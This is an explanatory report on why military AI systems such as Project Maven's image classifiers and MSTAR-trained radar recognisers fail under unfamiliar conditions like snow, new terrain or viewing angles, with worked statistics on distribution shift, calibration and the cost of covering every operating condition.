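# Military AI and the limits of training data: why systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, and what it would cost to cover them all

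## How a trained system depends on its data

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in drone and satellite pictures, sort radar returns, spot malicious software, manage supplies and fly aircraft. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program thousands of recorded examples, and the program derives a rule for recognising a tank, for instance, instead of following one that engineers wrote. The method has proved powerful, but the finished system depends on its examples. A program trained only on desert pictures may do badly with a tank in snow. Military testers, researchers and arms-control diplomats have argued for years about how much of this problem better data can solve.

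### Training, labels and tests

Training usually relies on examples that pair an input, such as an aerial photograph, with the correct answer, such as "tank" or "truck". This answer is called the label, and in most cases a person attached it by hand. The program uses a long chain of multiplications and additions to turn the photograph into a score for each possible answer. The adjustable numbers in that chain, the model's parameters, typically start out random, so the first guesses are useless. An optimisation procedure then measures the error between the guesses and the labels and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times, until the error stops falling.

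The training procedure keeps whatever separates the labels in this particular collection, whether or not it is part of a tank. If most of the tanks are on pale open ground and most of the trucks are on roads, using the pale ground to tell them apart lowers the error just as using the turret does, and the model may come to depend on both.

Engineers guard against the most basic failures by testing a model on data it was not trained on. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, describes the standard practice. Developers train on most of their data and withhold some, typically 10 to 20%, to choose between versions of the model. A separate evaluator then scores the finished model on a test set the developers have never seen. The separation matters because a model can memorise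 its training examples, so that its error on them keeps falling while its error on new ones rises. Brown and colleagues criticise the defence community for skipping these practices in many cases and so overestimating what its models could do.

A system's training distribution is the range of situations in its training examples and how often each occurs. If the test images and the images in service both come from this distribution, the score on held-out test images estimates performance in service, and ordinary statistics gives the margin of error. At about 94% accuracy on 1,000 test images, the standard error is less than one percentage point. If the images in service come from somewhere else, that margin doesn't apply to them. Ten thousand test images from the same desert would make the desert score more precise but leave performance in snow as uncertain as before. Brown and colleagues explain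 that more samples reduce the scatter of the estimate, but the samples must also be more varied to reduce its bias.

Coverage is the share of relevant operating conditions that the training or test data represent. An operating condition is one combination of target, sensor and environment, such as a partly hidden tank seen from a low angle in snow. *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter in a report on how the Air Force should test AI from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sets soundness and completeness as goals for a body of data. Data are sound if each example is a legitimate instance of what the system could receive, and complete if the examples cover all the potential inputs. The National Academies committee considers completeness much harder to achieve.

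### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it learned from. The three main kinds require different remedies. Below, x is the input and y is the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between input and correct answer, P(y|x), stays the same. Snow can hide the ground and half of a tank, for example, but the correct label is still "tank". *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), another chapter of the National Academies' Air Force report, warns that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in those conditions. The committee also mentions less noticeable causes of such shifts, including slow changes in a landscape, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software. It regards detecting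 these shifts as a major challenge, which is understandable because the camera keeps working and the pictures may look normal to a person.

Label shift is a change in how often each kind of object appears, while the objects themselves look the same. Decoys are the obvious military example. Suppose a detector flags 90% of real missile launchers and 10% of inflatable ones. On a test range with 90 launchers and 10 decoys, it flags 81 launchers and one decoy, so nearly 99% of its alarms are correct. If an enemy then sets out 900 decoys among 90 launchers, the detector flags 81 launchers and 90 decoys. More than half of its alarms are now false, although it recognises each kind of object as well as it did on the range.

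The third kind, a change in the link between input and correct answer, is usually called concept shift. Suppose civilian trucks that carried vegetables last month now carry weapons. They look the same in photographs, but the correct label is different, so P(y|x) has changed. Old data are harmful here because every archived picture of such a truck labelled "civilian" trains the model towards an answer that may now be wrong, and a larger archive strengthens the effect. New labels may not solve the problem either. If 30% of outwardly identical trucks have weapons under the tarpaulin, a program that uses only the picture can be right about at most 70% of them, and only by labelling them all civilian.

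An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training distribution. A typical classifier has a fixed list of answers and divides 100% of its confidence among them for every input, so it still labels an object that belongs nowhere on the list as "tank" or "truck", sometimes with a high score. The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that AI models "do not know what they do not know" and cannot robustly detect such inputs.

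Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a modest change in conditions, often one that a person would barely notice. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85. It also describes an October 2020 presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same demonstration, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

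Brown and colleagues want evaluators to test for brittleness directly by plotting a model's error against the size of the change in its inputs. A robust model's error rises gradually as the change grows. They would prefer such a model even if it does slightly worse than a brittle one on the original test. In that case, a contest between suppliers that counted only the original test would select the brittle model.

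### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of desert images correctly but 30% of snow images. The army that bought it tested it on images that were almost all of desert, with a few from snowy high ground, and later deployed it in a northern winter.

| | Accuracy | Share of images in the test | Share of images in the winter campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 95% | 98% | 20% |
| Snow | 30% | 2% | 80% |
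| Overall score | | 93.7% | 43% |

The test score is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30% = 93.7%. The campaign score is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 30% = 43%. The classifier's parameters are the same in both cases, and the 93.7% was accurate for the test mix.

An alert evaluator could have predicted this. Brown and colleagues advise measuring performance on separate subsets of the test set, even when nobody knows how common each condition will be. The estimates for rare conditions are imprecise, however. A test set of 1,000 images with 2% snow contains 20 snow images, of which this classifier gets six right. The standard error on that 30% is about ten percentage points, so the forecast for the winter campaign is 43%, give or take eight points. Even with that uncertainty, the forecast is low enough to stop a deployment.

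The standard way to correct this kind of shift without new images is reweighting. During training, the developers multiply the error on each example by a weight, so that the weighted collection has the mix they expect in use. The weight is the share in use divided by the share in training, which is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40 for snow and 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2, for desert. Among 10,000 training images, the 200 snow images then count as 8,000 and the 9,800 desert images as 2,000.

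The mix is right, but the information is thin. Two hundred pictures carry four fifths of the lesson, along with every accident in them. If fifty of them came from one aircraft on one overcast afternoon, the light of that afternoon gets a weight of 40 too. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (200 × 40² + 9,800 × 0.204²) ≈ 312

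The 10,000 images give a weighted average about as precise as an average of 312 images drawn directly from the winter campaign, though the formula does not predict how accurate the retrained classifier will be. If the collection had only two snow images, the weight would rise to 4,000 and the 10,000 images would be equivalent to about three. If it had none, the weight would be 0.80 divided by zero, and weighting could not help because there would be no snow images to weight.

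Reweighting also assumes that the developers know the 80% figure in advance, which means forecasting where and in what season the army will fight, and that the snow in the archive resembles the snow at the front. If either assumption fails, or the archive has no snow, the army needs more images. Training on 10,000 images in the right mix would take 8,000 snow images, 7,800 more than the army has. It can record them or make synthetic data using simulation, rendering or a generative model.

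### Why war is harder than business

A company with a gap in its training data usually knows where to find the missing examples. Self-driving cars are a fair comparison with military systems, since they too must recognise objects outdoors. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) notes that the vast majority of self-driving development and deployment has taken place in San Francisco, and that the US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes that occur while some form of autonomy is engaged. Developers therefore work with much the same streets every day and have a growing record of failures to learn from. Even so, Cummings lists missed detections among the general types of crash.

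Armies usually have neither advantage, partly because wars are rare. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a system's ability to predict combat outcomes may be limited because data about combat are limited. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A peacetime test range can supply data on how a shell flies, but little on what an enemy commander will do when his flank gives way.

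Data is also hard to collect at the front. Kott's (2018) *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the battlefield as a place of rubble and rapid change that yields few samples, hardly any of them usefully labelled. Machine learning has advanced a great deal in the eight years since, which dates his assessment of it more than his description of the battlefield. According to the National Academies, a developer who wants to retrain a fielded system needs equipment on the spot to collect organised samples of the new situation, and must then either retrain there or send the data home, evaluate the new version and deploy it again. Kott also expected the enemy to jam communications, and a jammed radio link would interrupt this process just after conditions have changed.

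Each side also hides its equipment and habits from the other, so evaluators often know little about the true distribution. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the contested environments in which the military works. A state's own services keep records from one another too.

The last difference is the enemy's interference, since an adaptive opponent, unlike snow, studies the classifier. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, treat machine learning as a way to make predictions with fewer resources. They argue that once AI becomes good at predicting the solution to a problem, a savvy adversary will try to change the problem and may also poison the training data.

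Some military tasks have plenty of data. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse and by whether the goal is easy or difficult to define. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so they expect many tasks there to be fully automated. Strategy and command have neither, and they expect people to keep the advantage. They see a particular danger where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine can then act immediately on a bad prediction and cause, for example, a targeting error.

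### Collection problem or permanent condition

People interpret these facts in two ways. Some see a gap in the data as a collection problem, meaning that somebody failed to record, share or label the right examples and that investment can fix it. American policy in 2026 leans this way. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy, the department promises to focus investment on several American advantages, including "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations (Department of War, 2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke the same month of an "asymmetric data advantage" that no other military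 can replicate, and said that the services would have to open their data silos. In May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Operation Epic Fury, an American combat operation, was proving the worth of data-centric warfare, and that the remaining question was how to scale it to more than three million users.

The worked example supports this position. The 7,800 missing snow images have been identified and priced, and the army could collect them without any scientific discovery. Brown and colleagues add that better computing has made large datasets easier to build and analyse, though they acknowledge that some programmes have found the cost prohibitive. But two decades of records can be a large volume of data and still leave out important conditions. Much of that archive comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, and much of it concerns insurgents, so for a war against a large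 modern army in a cold climate it may have the same gap as the 98% desert collection, on a larger scale. Success in one operation is similarly limited evidence, because it is in effect a good test score on data from one distribution.

The second position is mainly that of Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote *Known Unknowns* (2021) for UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research. Holland Michel writes that, to perform as intended, an autonomous system needs data from its surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to develop and test it. Conflict interferes with all four. In a passage quoted by Popular Science, he writes that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample on which engineers build and verify a system. The system may therefore perform worse in use than in tests, and some failures will be "both inevitable and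 impossible to anticipate". The title refers to these failures, because a commander can know that the system will fail somewhere without knowing where.

The below-freezing example is "inevitable" but not "impossible to anticipate". Given enough deployments, a system trained without winter data will encounter winter, but its developers can foresee this and collect images somewhere cold, such as Alaska. Popular Science gives an example closer to Holland Michel's meaning, in which an infrared sensor detects the heat of several clustered radiators and reports them as people. Radiators are easy to photograph, but nobody thinks to do so until the system has made the mistake, and soldiers whose tests never showed the error have no reason to doubt the report.

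The National Academies committee takes a middle position on this point. It recommends the usual remedies, such as synthetic data, expert knowledge and retraining. But it also says that no single dataset can represent all possible scenarios, that events that have not yet occurred can enter the data only through simulation, and that gaps in the data are very difficult to find.

A fair objection to Holland Michel is that inevitable failures can still be rare. Shells fail to explode and soldiers misidentify targets, and armies tolerate both. He grants that all complex weapons fail, but he said in the press release from UNIDIR (2021) that autonomous ones differ because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". His argument depends mainly on "wide". If more data made the unforeseen failures rare and small, the argument would still be valid but would lose most of its practical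 force.

The positions also lead to different spending, since someone who holds the first buys sensors, storage and labelling, while someone who holds the second narrows the system's use. UNIDIR's research supports narrower use. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) reports that constrained autonomy, in specific tasks under specific conditions, could be feasible and lawful, while systems that carry out every step of a mission alone probably are not. Past cases can help decide between the positions. The first gains support where engineers fixed a failure by adding the missing condition to the training data at a price an army could pay, and loses it where new failures kept arising from conditions that nobody had listed, or where an opponent produced them on purpose.

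## Target recognition in unfamiliar views and terrain: the Air Force test and Project Maven

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described how an experimental target recognition program failed when the viewing angle changed. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on its first images, which showed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

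The 90% is the program's own estimate of its success on the new data, and the 25% is its actual accuracy on that data. The article gives no score for the original data, so these figures don't show how much accuracy fell. The 90% could mean either that the program's average confidence was 90% or that its confidence passed some threshold in 90% of cases.

The 25% figure is also hard to interpret because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once. Suppose the program had learned from images with one missile, each new image contained four, and it reported only one per image. It would find 25% of the missiles even if the overhead view caused no errors. The article doesn't say how many images the Air Force used or what counted as a correct answer, so the test is better evidence that such failures happen than of how large they usually are.

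Simpson said, "we fed it the wrong training data." Missy Cummings, whose work on self-driving cars came up earlier, similarly says in the article that systems become brittle when developers have too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. According to the article, armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery and very little of other kinds. If so, the Air Force program lacked the view that is usually easier to supply, although pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce from any angle. Retraining the program on overhead images and testing it again would have checked Simpson's diagnosis, but the article doesn't report a retest.

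### Why a wrong answer can carry high confidence

Simpson considered the low accuracy less worrying than the high confidence. If a program is right a quarter of the time and reports about 25% confidence, a commander can work around it because staff will check everything, but they have no reason to check if it reports 90% confidence.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate at every confidence level. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. If the Air Force program's average confidence was 90%, it was 65 percentage points above the program's success rate on the new data.

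Such errors follow from the way a typical classifier computes its confidence. It converts each answer's score, z, to a percentage with the formula

confidence in answer i = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose an image gets scores of 4 for "missile", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "building". The formula converts these to 90%, 7% and 3%. A strange image that matches nothing well might get scores of −6, −8.5 and −9.5. The confidence in "missile" would still be 90%, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores. High confidence therefore means that "missile" scored well ahead of the other answers, even if the image looks little like a missile.

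Training also tends to widen the gaps between scores. Once a model labels every training image correctly, its measured error can still fall if the winning scores move further ahead, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Doubling the first set of scores to 8, 3 and 1 raises the confidence from 90% to 99%. An unfamiliar image can also widen the gaps. If a model relies on long bright shapes to recognise missiles, a long bright roof seen from above may score higher as a missile than any missile in the training set.

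Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, called the temperature, chosen using held-out data. A temperature of 2 would lower the 90% in the example to 68%. But the right constant for oblique views may be wrong for overhead ones. Dividing every score by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so the Air Force program would have given the same answers with less confidence, and its accuracy would still have been 25%.

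### Detecting unfamiliar images

The natural response is to add a check, called out-of-distribution detection, that compares each image with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. In the simplest version, developers set a confidence threshold that, say, 95% of familiar images pass, and the system refers any image below it to an analyst. This depends on confidence falling when the images are unfamiliar, and in Simpson's test it did not. If the average confidence there was 90%, at least half of the answers must have had a confidence of 80% or more, and an 80% threshold would have let them through.

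Another method measures distance. Just before it computes the final scores, a classifier has reduced the image to a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. The detector compares this list, f, with the average list for the training images of each class, μ, and allows for how much the features normally vary:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ is the matrix that records how the features vary together. For a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose that among training images of tanks, brightness has a standard deviation of 5 and length has a standard deviation of 1. An image four units brighter than average is only 0.8 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable, but the system flags an image four units longer than average because it is four standard deviations away.

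A detector based on distance can catch the strange image with the negative scores. But training may discard features that did not help separate the labels, so a vehicle missing from the collection can have almost the same features as a tank. Snow can cause the opposite error by changing many features at once, so that the detector rejects an image the classifier would have labelled correctly. A stricter threshold reduces the first type of error but increases the second. No detector of this kind can flag civilian trucks that have started to carry weapons under their tarpaulins, because their images resemble those in the training data.

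The check's usefulness also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. The table assumes 10,000 images and a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

| | Usual terrain, 1% unfamiliar | Winter campaign, 80% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images flagged | 90 of 100 | 7,200 of 8,000 |
| Familiar images flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 99% |
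| Unfamiliar images that pass | 10 | 800 |

On the usual terrain, most flags are false alarms, and analysts may learn to ignore them. In the winter campaign, nearly all of the 7,300 flags are correct. They give the army a valuable early warning that its classifier is unsuited to the conditions, but analysts then have to do most of the work that the classifier was meant to do.

Better detectors would improve these numbers, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) proved that in several general settings, including cases where familiar and unfamiliar examples overlap, no program that trains only on familiar examples can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for every set of unfamiliar examples that might turn up later, even as its training set grows.

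Suppose an army uses a detector to accept familiar images and reject unfamiliar ones. 10% of its familiar images are hazy, and half of the images it will meet in use are unfamiliar. The detector should accept hazy images if none of the unfamiliar images are hazy, and reject them if all of the unfamiliar images are. The training data are identical in both cases, so a million more training images would not show which one the army will face. A detector that accepts hazy images will be wrong about half of all images in the second case, when the best rule would have been wrong about only 5%. A detector that rejects them will make needless errors on 5% of images in the first case.

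Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible. In one case, the number of possible images is finite, familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, and the model is flexible enough to draw any boundary between them. Detectors can therefore still be useful, but any guarantee depends on an assumption about what they will encounter, and in war the enemy has some control over that.

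### Project Maven, from desert to snow

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, has encountered several of these shifts in the field. Much of the public evidence on its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed many of the people involved for a book. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, wonders whether some of them gave Manson a selective account. They did tell Manson about many failures, though.

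Project Maven began in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The team had several years of archived footage, but Manson told The Wire China that it was unusable, partly because the team could not integrate it with current systems, so they had to set up a new supply of video. Military volunteers labelled it inconsistently, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then turned to commercial firms, with mixed results.

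By the end of 2017, Maven had algorithms in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explains that they examined each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered. At 30 frames a second, an algorithm that detects an object in 80% of frames misses it in six frames each second. The special operators found the flickering distracting and disconnected the software. They started using it again after a specialist sent by the project helped them tune it, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Kraus reports that even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

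Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a much higher accuracy, about 80%, a week into combat trials during an early deployment in the Middle East. The difference may be partly due to location, and it may also be partly due to how accuracy was measured. For example, if a video contains 100 vehicles and an algorithm marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, an official could report either that it found 80% of the vehicles or that 56% of its detections were wrong.

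The algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions. When US forces used them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, according to Manson. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian equipment for the Ukrainians. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not recognise tanks, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so the Americans could not use them to assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

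The staff obtained more satellite images, especially of the long line of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the companies retraining the algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover, although Manson told The Wire China that this took time. By May, Kraus reports, the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, sharing 70 on some days and as many as 267 in one day.

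This episode supports the view that gaps in data are a collection problem more than any other in Maven's history. Engineers identified the missing conditions, obtained images of them and saw the scores rise within months. But they could get those images only because the invasion had already started and the Russians had lined up their tanks on a road. Manson points out that such a delay matters most in the opening days of a war, when an army most needs speed. The season also complicates the evidence, because the snow melted between February and May, making the algorithms' task easier while the companies were improving them.

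Bloomberg's figures from 2024 suggest that snow was still a problem two years later. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary, *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine’s battlefields*, soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven scored closer to 60%, and 30% in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, attributes the 84% to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, refers to "objects" rather than "a tank", and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts. Neither summary makes clear whether the task was to name a vehicle in a picture or to find it in a wide landscape, which is much harder. They also don't give a human score for snow, and people may well do worse in snow too.

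In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels before any war and train algorithms on them. Officials later showed the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson told The Wire China this year that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. One cause she mentions is ocean spray. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop on the lens can make the algorithm lose the ship it is tracking. Training on more pictures taken through wet lenses might help a little, as would adding a second camera.

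These figures predate much of the growth in the system around the algorithms. Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir built for the project, displays detections on a map with other intelligence, outlining potential targets in yellow and marking friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* reports that the Pentagon has made it a program of record, which gives it dedicated funding. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a Pentagon AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The article also reports officials' claim that they used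 Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

That number is weak evidence of how well the algorithms recognise things. Bateman and Manson report that Maven Smart System takes in some 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals. A target on the list may have come from any of these feeds or from a file that analysts compiled years ago. Large language models also now speed up parts of the work, but they don't look for targets in images. To judge the image algorithms, one would need to know how many of their detections in Iran were correct and how many targets they missed.

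### Speed, checking and updates

Maven's supporters can accept the 2024 figures and still defend the system, mainly by arguing that an algorithm can search far more territory than people can and leave the checking to them. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over an area and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the imagery. If they recognize 84% of the tanks in it, they find 84. An algorithm that searches all the imagery and detects 60% of the tanks gives them 600 to check, and if they confirm 84% of those, they find 504. Even if it detects only 30%, in snow, they find 252, three times as many as without the algorithm. This assumes that the 60% is the share of tanks found and that false alarms don't use up the analysts' time. If half of the detections were false, the analysts would have 1,200 to check in the first case, and in snow they could have many more to check for each real tank.

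The reduction in staff is easier to document. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had used more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

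That is enough time for an analyst who really looks to reject a tree that the algorithm has marked as a tank. According to Kraus, one officer described approving detections in rapid succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told Hendrix that people originally acted at six points in the decision cycle, and that with Maven, computers replace them at three, while at one a person only supervises. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. In the Iran war, however, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Wall Street Journal warning that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded.

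Checking works best when people have an independent idea of what the answer should be. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues for keeping uses of AI narrow so that operators have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. An analyst who knows missiles could have caught the mistakes in Simpson's test by looking at the pictures. But someone who sees only the algorithm's detections cannot correct for the tanks it misses, which at a 60% detection rate is four in ten.

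The corps also updates the algorithms on what Probasco describes as a 90-day cycle, in which developers revise the system and soldiers test it in exercises. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it across a range of weather. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, said in 2024 that each cycle had improved on the 2020 baseline. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that he still gave Maven a "C". In the procedure he described, the system flags a tank and an analyst confirms it. This is a good way to count false alarms, but somebody also has to search the images in which the system found nothing to count the tanks it missed.

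A 90-day cycle suits gradual changes such as the turn of the seasons. For a sudden move to new terrain, the corps depends on emergency retraining, as in Ukraine, and on analysts who can take over in the meantime, but no analyst can take over for a drone that has lost its radio link. Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones for which the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms, partly because the software was late and hard to fit to so many different aircraft and boats. People in the programme told Manson they would accept more errors at sea than in a city. They reason that once a war has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave, an algorithm need only detect a ship, not identify it. That would be safe only if the civilian ships really had left and the Navy could keep its own vessels out of the area.

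## Radar target recognition: counting the conditions to be covered

Radar avoids some of the trouble Project Maven had with cameras because it supplies its own illumination and works at night and through cloud. But a vehicle's radar image also changes with conditions that hardly affect a photograph. In the 1990s the US military set out to list those conditions and measure their effects. Its list gives a rough idea of how many combinations a training collection would have to cover, and later experiments help show which conditions matter.

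### How radar images a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies, and the delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. To separate objects at the same distance, the radar combines the echoes from a stretch of its path, as if it had one very long antenna. The smallest difference in distance that it can resolve depends on its bandwidth, B, the range of frequencies in each pulse:

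resolution = c / 2B

Here c is the speed of light. A bandwidth of 1,200 MHz gives a resolution of 12.5 cm. At a coarser resolution of 30 cm, a tank seven metres long and 3.5 metres wide fills about 270 cells of the image. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a Lincoln Laboratory report on automatic target recognition, gives 50 to 100 pixels as the usual minimum for recognising a target.

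In a radar image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. The bright points come from corners between the tank's panels, which reflect radio waves straight back to the radar, while the smooth panels reflect them away. The length of the shadow depends on the depression angle, which is how far below horizontal the radar points. A tank 2.3 metres high casts a shadow of about 8.6 metres at 15° and about 1.3 metres at 60°.

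The image is even more sensitive to the aspect angle, meaning which side of the vehicle faces the radar. When two surfaces lie in the same cell, their echoes reinforce each other or cancel out. Suppose a radar with a wavelength of 3.1 cm is pointed at two equally bright corners, side by side and 30 cm apart. If the vehicle turns by 1.5°, one corner is about 8 mm further away than the other, so the echoes cancel and the bright spot goes dark. This produces a grainy pattern called speckle. Dudgeon writes that a change of a few degrees can alter the speckle significantly while barely changing the vehicle's shape, so recognition programs generally treat it as random.

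The crew can change the image too. Turning the turret moves a large group of reflectors, and open hatches, fuel drums, toolboxes and towing cables add or remove smaller ones. Some camouflage netting is designed to scatter radar waves. A nearby tree can hide the vehicle in its radar shadow, or appear on top of the vehicle in the image if the treetop is the same distance from the radar. Dudgeon calls measuring, storing and modelling all these variations in combination "an onerous task indeed".

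### MSTAR and its operating conditions

The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, took on this task in the 1990s. Its engineers did not expect to record every condition. Keydel, Lee and Moore explained in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that software that compares targets with measured images works only in the scenarios its reference database contains. MSTAR instead used computer models to predict how a vehicle would look in a hypothetical scenario, so its software could adapt to new scenarios without retraining. According to Ross and Mossing (1999), regular independent evaluations also helped the programme develop ways to assess whether a recognition system could be extended and scaled up.

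The programme's most lasting product, however, was its measured images. Researchers have used them ever since to train programs that have the limitation Keydel and colleagues described. The public collection has 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 truck and a bulldozer. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports a radar resolution of one foot and coverage of all 360° of aspect angle. Other conditions vary much less. Most of the public images come from one grassy site and have a depression angle of 15° or 17°, and the images at other depression angles don't include every vehicle.

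Researchers test recognition programs under standard and extended operating conditions. In the standard tests, a program typically trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and has to recognise the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, at 15°. Extended conditions include a larger change in depression angle, moved parts such as a turned turret, and a different version of the vehicle.

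Modern networks score about 99% under standard conditions. Under extended conditions, accuracy depends on what changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes these conditions as still a significant challenge overall, but reports that many algorithms have reached peak performance on MSTAR's tests of changed viewing angle and vehicle version. A change of ground, which MSTAR's own images hardly test, lowers accuracy more. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell to 50–60% after researchers replaced the ground around the test vehicles.

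The 99% figure measures only the classifier, the last of three stages in the system that Novak (1993) describes in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*. The first two stages are a prescreener, which searches for bright spots, and a discriminator. The usual test leaves them out because MSTAR's images are small cut-outs with the vehicle in the middle.

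### Counting the combinations

Engineers working with MSTAR knew that it left out many real-world conditions. In *SAR ATR: So What's the Problem? An MSTAR Perspective* (1999), Ross and colleagues compared the conditions a recognition system could meet with those MSTAR had collected. They considered the target's type, version, equipment, moving parts and damage; the surrounding terrain, vegetation, snow and neighbouring objects; and sensor properties such as frequency, depression angle and signal quality. They concluded that the field would eventually have to understand the full range of these conditions before it truly knew the problem. They named about 20 factors. If each had only two possible values, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or roughly a million.

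A more realistic example uses fewer factors with more values. Suppose an army wants to recognise 20 vehicles from 72 aspect angles, one every 5°, and six depression angles. It expects five backgrounds, four sets of fitted equipment and four levels of concealment, and its radar has three modes.

20 × 72 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 2,073,600

MSTAR's public images would fill 0.7% of these combinations even if no two of them showed the same one.

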